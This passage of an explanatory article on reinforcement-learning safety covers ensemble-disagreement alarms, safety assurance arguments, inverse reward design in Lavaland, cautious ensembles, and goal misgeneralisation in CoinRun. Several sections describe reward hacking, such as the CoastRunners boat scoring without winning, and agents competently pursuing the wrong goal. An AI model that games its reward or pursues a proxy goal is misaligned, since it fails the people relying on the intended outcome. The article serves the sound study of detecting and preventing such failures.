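| Agent's position | Votes with the unfamiliar obstacle | Votes with a familiar one | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the obstacle, one clearly best move | 3-3-2-2 | 10-0-0-0 | 18.5 |
| On a diagonal, far from the obstacle | 5-5-0-0 | 5-5-0-0 | 0 |
| On a diagonal, beside the obstacle | 3-3-2-2 | 5-5-0-0 | 6 |
| On a diagonal, all ten drive at the obstacle | 10-0-0-0 | 5-5-0-0 | −12.5 |

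In the second row, the false alarm disappears as intended. In the third row, the agents already split 5 to 5 in familiar conditions, so delta cannot exceed 6.25. A threshold of 7 would therefore catch the danger in the first row but miss the same confusion on a diagonal. In the last row, delta is negative because the agents have become more unanimous, though they are wrong. Eilers and colleagues tried both setting negative values to zero and taking their absolute value, but only the absolute value could raise an alarm here.

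Counting votes also discards which action each agent chose. Suppose five agents go up and five go right beside a familiar obstacle, while five go down and five go left beside an unfamiliar one. Every agent has changed its action, but delta is zero.

A more basic difficulty is finding the familiar counterpart. In the grid, the researchers knew which obstacle was new and could replace it with a familiar one. A robot in an office would first have to recognise that an object was unfamiliar, which is most of what the alarm was meant to detect. Eilers and colleagues used a single unfamiliar obstacle for simplicity and leave the search for a suitable counterpart to future work.

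### Fewer missed obstacles at the same rate of false alarms

On the coloured grids, the raw vote count showed extra disagreement around the unfamiliar obstacle, on top of the disagreement already there. A familiar obstacle in the same place changed the pattern much less. The subtraction left a patch, which Eilers and colleagues describe as "not totally sharp", around the unfamiliar obstacle. To check that the method would carry over, they repeated the test with the obstacle near the top of the grid, where the agents already disagreed for harmless reasons.

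The 2023 paper also reports error rates, averaged over all positions of the agent and the unfamiliar obstacle. A miss occurs when enough of the ensemble would hit the obstacle on the next move but no alarm sounds. A false alarm occurs when an alarm sounds while the agent is outside a box drawn around the obstacle.

| | No alarm fitted | Vote count alone | Vote count with delta |
|---|---|---|---|
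| Misses per 1,000 | 41.61 | 3.86 | 2.45 |
| False alarms per 1,000 | none | 114.9 | 112.2 |

Eilers and colleagues tuned the two alarms to nearly equal rates of false alarms so that their misses could be compared. The benefit of ignoring ties therefore appears as fewer misses, because an alarm that no longer goes off on the diagonals can be more sensitive elsewhere. They report that delta reduces misses by a factor of about 1.75 compared with the vote count alone and about 20 compared with no alarm, but the factors calculated from their figures are about 1.6 and 17. Most of the improvement comes from the vote count, which alone cuts misses by a factor of nearly 11 compared with no alarm.

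These numbers rest on some generous assumptions. No backup policy took control in the experiment, so Eilers and colleagues assumed that whenever the alarm sounded, the agent would take another route and avoid the obstacle. They also adjusted several settings, including the size of the box and the share of the ensemble that had to be heading for a collision to trigger the alarm, and they don't mention measuring the final results on a separate set of situations. If both averages cover the same positions, the better alarm produces nearly three false alarms for every collision it prevents. In a grid, false alarms only slow the agent down, but a vehicle that stops without reason on a busy road may cause an accident.

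*Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schmoeller da Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2023) provides some support from a less artificial setting. In its simulations, which were aimed at industrial applications, uncertainty estimates helped to identify situations where agents could cause accidents around unfamiliar kinds of obstacle.

### Other ways to allow for several good actions

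Later work on robots has run into the same problem, mostly in imitation learning, where a robot learns by copying demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. People demonstrate different ways of doing a task, and a modern policy may reproduce them all, passing an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the variance of such a policy's actions is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty. They measure entropy instead, which is low when the actions form a few tight groups, even if the groups are far apart.

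Suppose a robot approaching an obstacle samples ten steering commands between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right). If five are −1 and five are 1, the variance is 1, even though every command belongs to a sensible plan. If the ten are spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9, several would steer into the obstacle, but the variance is only 0.33. When the commands are sorted into ten bins, the first set has an entropy of 1 bit and the second about 3.3 bits, so entropy correctly ranks the second set higher. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar measure, which groups sampled actions by similarity and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. This is close to counting votes in an ensemble, except that the votes come from sampling one policy repeatedly.

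Entropy alone does not remove the tie problem, because a split between two good actions still has more entropy than unanimity. Römer and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the observations are unfamiliar. To test this, they train a small network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations and differ more on new ones. The alarm sounds only if the observations have been unfamiliar *and* the entropy of the actions has been high over a short period. Both thresholds come from a few successful runs, so the method needs no recorded failures. Römer and colleagues report more accurate and earlier warnings than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

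This alarm should not go off at a familiar tie, because nothing in the scene is new. It reaches the same result as delta to ID without anyone having to find and replace the strange object. It may still miss the last case in the table, where all the agents confidently drive at the obstacle, because their entropy would be low.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tries to keep the choice between good actions out of the measurement from the start. It makes slightly altered copies of one trained robot policy and gives every copy the same random numbers for generating its action. Differences between the copies should then come from the altered parameters, not from one copy happening to sample "left" and another "right". This would probably not help the gridworld agents, because they trained separately and chance had already settled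 each one's habit by the end of training.

One could also prevent the agents' habits from diverging. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) observes that several optimal policies for one task typically visit different states or take different actions. To avoid this, the paper trains policies to copy the same expert and keeps those that behave identically in the original task, although they differ internally. An ensemble built this way would have no disagreement in familiar states to subtract. However, the paper uses such ensembles to improve performance when conditions change, not as an alarm. Every policy would also copy the expert's arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

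Disagreement is still not a dependable sign of danger. The robots in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) show that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to failure. Disagreement can also stop tracking error far from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), five models predicted what would happen next in an environment. Their disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with their errors in situations that a policy for the task would reach, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random behaviour.

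Thresholds can also fail. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that penalises a learner when an ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold set using expert data. When a learner represented its actions with a different probability distribution from the ensemble's, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the learner received a positive reward almost everywhere.

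### The safety argument and its defeaters

Even a good detector is useful for safety only if its warnings relate to an increase in risk and come early enough for the system to reach a safe state. Eilers and colleagues therefore put their alarm into an assurance argument, drawn in the Goal Structuring Notation, in which engineers break a top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and record their assumptions. Their top-level claim is that the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is low enough. The alarm is one of several measures that support this claim. It operates while the system is in use, whereas better training would reduce errors beforehand.

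A defeater is a reason such an argument might fail even though its evidence looks good. Eilers and colleagues group their examples by the part of the argument each one undermines. The *context* may be wrong because the engineers described the operating environment incompletely or overestimated the robot's perception. The *evidence* may be weak because it is hard to test for rare situations nobody has thought of. The *inference* may fail because the engineers wrongly believe they have dealt with every cause of error. Confidence in the claim should grow as engineers eliminate defeaters or show that they hardly matter.

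Their main reply to the first defeater is the alarm itself, which is meant to provide an outside perspective on the learned component. They argue that such a perspective is needed to resolve "ontological" uncertainty, in which people do not realise that their knowledge of the system is incomplete. But the alarm consists of agents trained on the same task, so it is rather similar to the component it monitors. If a faulty camera made an obstacle invisible, every agent would presumably vote as if the path were clear.

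Eilers and colleagues answer the other two defeaters by repeating the process. In their example, the safety claim requires fewer than 3 misses per thousand. The first round adds the vote count, which falls short, so a second round adds delta to ID, which meets the limit. A third round could address the false alarms, which they leave for later. The illustrative limit happens to fall between the two measured values, so meeting it is little evidence that delta to ID would meet a real requirement.

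This loop is a sensible way to organise the work, but it can only repair weaknesses that someone has noticed. Eilers and colleagues do not work through each defeater, and they say they need more realistic applications to show whether they have considered all possible scenarios and whether the evidence would suffice for certification.

### An inappropriate reward function

In two sentences of the same discussion, Eilers and colleagues say that specification uncertainty is also a problem in reinforcement learning, for example when designers use inappropriate reward functions. They write that this "might manifest itself in a manner that appears to be epistemic uncertainty", although the root cause is "subtly different" from, for instance, a lack of training data.

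They suggest this as a possibility but do not explain how it would happen. Every test in the 2023 paper changes only the obstacles, not the reward. The paper is therefore evidence that an ensemble can disagree in familiar places for reasons other than missing data, but not that a wrong reward caused any of that disagreement.

The diagonals suggest one way it could, as the wet floor did at the fork. Eilers and colleagues call the two moves there "equally valid", but they are equal only under the written reward. Suppose that reward leaves out a stairwell the designers want the robot to avoid. Suppose also that from one square on a diagonal, going up first leads past the stairwell and going right first does not. Five agents go up and five go right.

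The plain vote count gives 6.25, low enough to trigger an alarm at a threshold of, say, 8. Delta to ID removes that alarm. Replacing an unfamiliar obstacle elsewhere in the grid with a familiar one does not change the votes on this square, so the difference is zero. The method treats all disagreement in familiar situations as harmless, so it would also hide missing data if the supposedly familiar situation were itself poorly learned. For example, a 3-3-2-2 split in both versions also gives zero. Römer and colleagues' alarm would probably not go off at the stairwell either, because the scene is familiar. But their robots learn from demonstrations, so the policy could at least have learned to avoid the stairwell if the demonstrators had avoided it.

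The safety argument offers only partial protection against a badly chosen reward. Its top-level claim is about collisions, which testers can count without consulting the reward, so the tests could reveal a reward that led agents to hit obstacles. They would not record an agent passing too close to a stairwell, because that is not a collision.

Going back to the plain vote count would not solve this, because it also raises an alarm at every harmless tie on the diagonals. Engineers could instead record the disagreement they subtract, show the designers where well-trained agents split, and ask them whether the robot's direction matters there. That record would be incomplete. Three columns and one row from the goal, the agents may all go the same way even though the reward favors neither direction, so the designers would not be asked about that square.

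## Terrain that the reward function never mentioned

The stairwell was on the map during training, so engineers could have asked the designers about it. A robot may also meet something that was missing from both its reward function and its training environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. After deployment, the robot comes to a field of lava. The perception system has never processed lava and classifies it more or less at random, so the reward for crossing it is also arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

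This is a gap in the specification, because Alice never decided how much to penalize crossing lava. It is also a gap in the training environments, because she would have seen the problem if she had tested the robot on one map with lava. Adding lava maps to training would help only if Alice watched what the robot did on them and changed the reward.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the intended reward from the written one. Alice wrote her reward with certain maps in mind and presumably checked that it worked there, so the robot can rely on it for those maps but should infer nothing from it about terrain they did not contain.

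The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features. For a trajectory $\xi$, the vector $\phi(\xi)$ might count the squares of each terrain that the robot crosses, and the return is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$ for some weights $w$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of a robot that pursues $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chooses her written weights with probability

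$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number $\beta$ represents Alice's skill. At zero she picks weights at random, and at high values she nearly always picks some that work well in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a candidate $w$ is the intended reward:

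$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, and $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over every reward Alice could have written. Without $Z(w)$, a candidate that gave a high reward to all behaviour would look probable just because its rewards were high. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly is rarely feasible, because each possible written reward requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

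### Two candidate rewards for lava

An example with invented numbers illustrates the inference. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over four squares of dirt or three of grass. Both candidate rewards give 10 for the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, without discounting. They differ only on lava, for which the first gives 0 and the second −20. Before reading Alice's reward, the robot assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the first candidate and 10 per cent to the second.

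Suppose Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she wrote the first. Under both candidates for the true reward, the dirt route is worth 6 and the grass route 4. With $\beta = 1$, each candidate therefore gives her choice a probability of $e^6/(e^6+e^4) \approx 0.88$. Since the two probabilities are equal, her choice is no evidence about lava, and the odds stay at 90 to 10. It is strong evidence about grass, however. If the second candidate had instead favoured grass, with −2 for dirt and −1 for grass, it would have given her choice a probability of only 0.007, and its share would have fallen from 10 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

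The robot now reaches a new map, where a shortcut crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses five squares of dirt.

| | Shortcut over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Return if lava costs nothing (90 per cent) | 8 | 5 |
| Return if lava costs 20 (10 per cent) | −12 | 5 |
| Average return | 6 | 5 |
| Worst return | −12 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. The posterior contained a warning, but averaging amounts to planning with a single mean reward, in which lava costs only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of candidates $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

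$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

This robot takes the detour. However, the result of worst-case planning depends on which return is set to zero. If we measure every return relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under both candidates and the detour scores −3 or 17. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the same rule sends the robot into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and compared several reference points. The average feature counts from training worked best in their tests. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step was also much more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because a small sample may not include a candidate that assigns a low reward to every terrain.

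The inference can also go wrong in the office with the vase. The vase stood in the training environment, and the written reward sent the robot through it. If the intended reward included the penalty of 20, that route was worth −9.9 and the way around 6.6, so a designer with $\beta = 1$ would have had less than a one in ten million chance of picking a reward that produced the first route. Without the penalty, the probability would have been about 0.82. A robot that began with even odds would become almost certain that its designers do not mind broken vases. A lower $\beta$ would weaken this conclusion but not reverse it. The method protects against an omission from the reward only if whatever was omitted was also missing from the training environments, or if the designers noticed and corrected what went wrong there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers'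 errors is simple and want to extend it to systematic mistakes.

### Experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. This version models the kind of reward hacking seen in CoastRunners, where a boat could score highly without winning the race. The posterior gives equal support to rewards that rely on either sensor, so a cautious robot heads for a square that both identify as the target. In both versions, robots that planned cautiously under the posterior entered lava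 less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

The harder versions had no feature for lava. Each terrain produced noisy 50-dimensional readings, and the designer had considered only dirt, grass and the target. When the written reward was a linear function of the raw readings, results were close to those in the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three known terrains, every method did much worse. On a map with several lava squares, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one for the target.

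The robot avoids lava in these experiments because lava is unfamiliar. The posterior does not identify lava as dangerous, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a key part of the solution.

### Asking the designer again

Several later papers collect more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. For each candidate for the intended reward, they then multiply the probabilities of the designer's rewards. In user studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, people needed 51.4 per cent less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all environments. Regret in new environments, meaning the return lost compared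 with the best behaviour under the intended reward, was 69.8 per cent lower.

These studies tested a narrower skill than knowing what one wants. In the gridworld, participants saw the path produced by a known reward and adjusted sliders until their own reward reproduced it, so the researchers had already decided what counted as good behaviour. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the posterior's average, ignoring the remaining uncertainty, so their robot would have taken the shortcut over lava in the table above.

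*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) deals with a different gap. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to put the second preference in the reward. In training the assistant correctly picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight, so she never notices the omission. The written reward reveals only which flight is best, not how she ranks the others. With the active method, she also chooses from a small set of rewards the one that gives the best result. In one such query, she chooses between an overnight flight for 6 dollars and a daytime flight for 8. She picks the daytime flight, which shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

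In simulations with an artificial designer, questions with few options led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five questions. However, Mindermann and colleagues point out that no such question can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was, because none of the rewards offered would produce behaviour involving lava there.

Showing the designer new environments could fill that gap. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot search a large collection of environments for the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The designer then revises the reward to work there too. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles, this method improved the car's behaviour in held-out environments faster. He and Dragan note that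 the collection has to cover what the robot will meet. A robot could show Alice a lava map before deployment only if someone had put lava into the collection.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Liampas (2023), collects its environments from real use instead. The robot stores the places it encounters until it has a batch, then asks the designer to compare rewards in each one. The answers update the robot's probabilities over reward functions, and the next batch starts from those. Until the answers arrive, the robot plans cautiously, either for the worst sampled reward in each state or for the average minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that, on 12 × 12 grids, the method was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones and adapted quickly to new features. When the robot first encounters lava, though, its cautious planning is its only protection, because the designer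 hasn't yet answered a question about lava.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

In the lava example, the designer had not settled the reward. A reward can also exist and be correct but remain hidden from the robot in some places. A plant-watering robot might learn from its owner's approval, which stops when the owner goes out. A monitored Markov decision process models this by adding a monitor that determines whether the agent sees each reward, though unseen rewards still count towards the return.

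In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards from the ones an agent has seen, then train the agent on the predictions. The agent tends plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for overwatering a plant and 0.2 for watering the floor.

In one version, the agent sees rewards only in the left half of the room. In theory it cannot solve this task, because the rewards on the left don't determine whether plants on the right need water. In practice it watered the plants properly in both halves. The network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, which worked because the plants were alike.

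The same assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the right half, where the agent loses a point for watering one. The cacti had a different code in the agent's input (0, 1, 1 instead of 1, 1, 0), but the agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. More practice in the right half would not correct this, because the agent sees no rewards there. Like the robot that had to tell phones from sweet wrappers, the agent needs more data about the reward.

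The 2025 paper calls this overgeneralisation and describes it informally as incorrect extrapolation of rewards. For the 2026 version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) added a definition. With $\hat R$ as the predicted reward and $r$ as the true one, overgeneralisation is the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r)^2 \mid r \text{ unseen}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - r)^2 \mid r \text{ seen}\right]}.$$

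A ratio near 1 means the network predicts unseen rewards about as well as seen ones, and a much larger ratio means it extrapolates badly. The ratio was 1.004 in the room with only ordinary plants and about 2 billion in the room with cacti.

The second figure is a poor measure of how badly the agent behaves. Its reported margin of error is over 30,000 times as large as the figure itself. The ratio also becomes very large because the error on seen rewards shrinks almost to zero during training. If the average error on the right stayed at 0.3 while the error on the left fell from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the ratio would rise from 3,000 to 30 million even if the agent watered no more cacti than before. A ratio of 1 could come from a network that predicts badly everywhere, so one needs to look at the two errors as well. Calculating the ratio also requires the true rewards in the unseen half, which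 an experimenter has but a deployed robot does not.

### Learning to be cautious

To reduce overgeneralisation, Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapt a method from *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025). It starts with an ensemble of networks that predict rewards. Training repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks and improves the policy's average performance under the $k$ networks where it does worst. Setting $k$-of-$N$ to 10-of-10 maximises the ordinary average, while 1-of-20 produces a very cautious policy.

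In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also take an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earns 0.25. After training on digits, it sees pictures of clothes. Suppose that, for a picture of a shoe, six of ten networks predict a reward of 0.6 for answering "7" and the other four predict 0. The average is 0.36, so a 10-of-10 policy would answer "7" rather than ask for help. The average of the worst five is 0.12, so a 5-of-10 policy would ask for help. Nobody told the agent that help is the safe choice, but it learned from the digits that asking for help always earns 0.25.

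When the researchers computed a separate policy for each new picture, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the handwritten letters. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of a policy that relied on a single network. The letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", tended to resemble digits. When one policy had to serve all the new pictures at once, the rates fell to 29 per cent for clothes and no more than 6 per cent for letters. In that case, the method looks for the networks that are worst on average across all the pictures, which may not be the worst for any particular one. On familiar digits, the most cautious policies asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time.

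Another task had no help action. Correctly naming a higher digit earned more, from 1 point for a zero to 10 for a nine, but a wrong answer also lost more, from about 0.22 points to 1.22. Cautious policies answered with lower digits when they saw clothes, which limited the possible loss. In a third task, help was available only when a signal was on, and asking at other times brought the highest penalty. The cautious policies often asked for help when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and answered with low digits instead.

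The last task is closer to the lava example. A car drives along a two-lane road and earns a point for each square it advances. During training, obstacles appear only beside the road, and the car loses points equal to twice its speed when it hits one. In the test, obstacles appear on the road. Policies that ignored uncertainty almost always drove at full speed, while cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks in the ensemble had extended the penalty for collisions from the roadside to the road, and planning for the worst gave those networks more influence.

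This kind of caution requires a fair amount of ordinary data. With slightly noisy rewards and only 1 per cent of the digits, a lower $k$ did not make the agent ask for help more often. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that the ensemble had not yet learned that asking for help reliably brings a reward. With 10 per cent of the digits, the link between a lower $k$ and asking for help was stronger than with the full set. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards.

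Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried the method with an ensemble of 500 networks on a version of the plant room that they call the botanical garden. This time the agent saw rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. The table, from the 2026 version, gives the number of waterings per episode in the right half.

| | Single network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
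|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New plant with code 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New plant with code 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The cautious policies watered the first new plant about a fifth as often as the policy based on a single network, without neglecting ordinary plants. But about 85 per cent of that reduction also appears under 10-of-10, which averages the networks and adds no aversion to risk. Caution accounts for the rest, a drop from 1.23 to 0.75. The figure for the single network is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

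The experiment treats less watering of new plants as an improvement, but as in the pot of gold example, a new plant might have needed the water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also do not report a cautious policy for the earlier room, where the agent had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, so the method remains untested on their clearest example of overgeneralisation.

### When no candidate is right

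Inverse reward design and the cautious ensembles both let a robot detect a gap in the specification by measuring the spread among candidate rewards. Planning for the worst candidate changes the robot's behaviour only if some candidate assigns a low enough reward to the new situation. Whether one does depends on which rewards the candidates can express and on what the robot can perceive.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. They give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. In a simplified version, suppose the target is pure yellow, grass pure green and lava pure red, and every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the three colour values. Yellow is red plus green, so the reward for the target must equal the reward for lava plus the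 reward for grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, for example, lava is worth 1.2. Every candidate that rewards the target and penalises grass therefore gives lava a higher reward than the target. Because the candidates don't differ on this, even the most cautious robot would drive into the lava.

Mindermann and colleagues observed a similar failure in their simulations. They made the intended reward depend on combinations of features, but let the inference consider only rewards that add the features up separately. The answers to the questions left little uncertainty about which of these rewards was intended, but regret in new environments was high. When the candidates included combinations of features, the same kind of question led to much better behaviour.

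The robot must also be able to tell the new thing from familiar ones. In Lavaland it did not need a feature called "lava", because lava produced unusual raw readings. The classifier removed most of that information by labelling every square as dirt, grass or target. If lava gave the same readings as dirt, every candidate reward function would assign the two terrains the same reward, and there would be no spread to detect. The same problem arises whenever the robot's features leave out something people care about.

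A distinct code is not enough either, since the cacti had one and the agent still watered them. The members of an ensemble also have to extrapolate differently from the same data, and random starting weights do not guarantee that they will. As at the fork, they may agree on the same mistake. Mindermann and colleagues could detect such a mistake because they had chosen the intended reward themselves and could measure regret against it.

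## A correct reward with missing training levels in CoinRun

In the cases so far, a wrong or incomplete reward could be mistaken for missing data. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. An agent trained with a correct reward on levels that are too alike may pursue the wrong goal so competently that the reward seems to be at fault. Researchers call this behaviour goal misgeneralisation.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles that kill on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

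In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place within the agent's reach. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

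An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

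The agent's score shows that the designers did not reward it for reaching the end, since it earns nothing when it runs past the coin. Someone who watched only the test levels could reasonably conclude otherwise. The circling boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, scored highly on its written reward. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to separate the two failures. Unintended behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward, but an agent that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly on the reward it trained on.

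Their formal definition also requires the agent to be competent. For a trajectory $\tau$, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over agents that each pursue some reward function $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which follow fixed rules without pursuing anything. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. On a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, against 0.07 for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths themselves, and say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The circling boat would presumably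 count as an agent too, so only the low-reward condition excludes cases of misspecified reward.

### Levels with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and raising that share improved it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent still coped with coins placed anywhere.

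The reward function was the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the change. If the programmers had mistakenly awarded the 10 points for touching the end wall, training with the coin always beside the wall would have produced much the same agent. The two rewards differ only in levels where the coin is elsewhere. Training on those levels can correct an agent rewarded for the coin, because it misses 10 points when it runs past, but an agent rewarded for the wall would still get its 10 points and keep running past the coin however many such levels it played.

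The new levels have to vary the coin's position, though. The original 100,000 had widely varied obstacles, but another 100,000 of the same kind would again have had the coin at the end. An engineer who added them and saw no improvement would be mistaken to conclude that the reward was at fault.

Even the right kind of variety can help only gradually. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse did better, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

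In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three similar tasks. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a simpler substitute called for different behaviour, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Under ordinary training, agents kept misgeneralising until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the tasks, one where a mouse sought cheese that usually lay in the corner and one where it had to collect keys and open chests. In the third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. Training for much longer on the dish task made the agents only slightly more robust.

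Levels that separate the two goals may have no effect on training if they are rare. Let $\alpha$ be their share of all levels, and scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner behaves perfectly in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each level that separates the goals, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, this mouse meets the stopping condition whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, for example when $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. This shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely.

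Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used an adversary that favours levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods they tried succeeded when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels distinguished the goals. One method, which also edits existing levels, could succeed even when none of the underlying levels did, if its edits could create such levels. In the keys and chests task, however, a version of this method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly.

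These methods rely on the reward being correct in the levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward is wrong in those levels, an adversary that seeks them out would train the agent more thoroughly on the designers' mistake.

Training can miss situations that arise late in an episode, just as it can miss level layouts. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In a test of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained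 on episodes of 200.

### Consistent preferences from missing data

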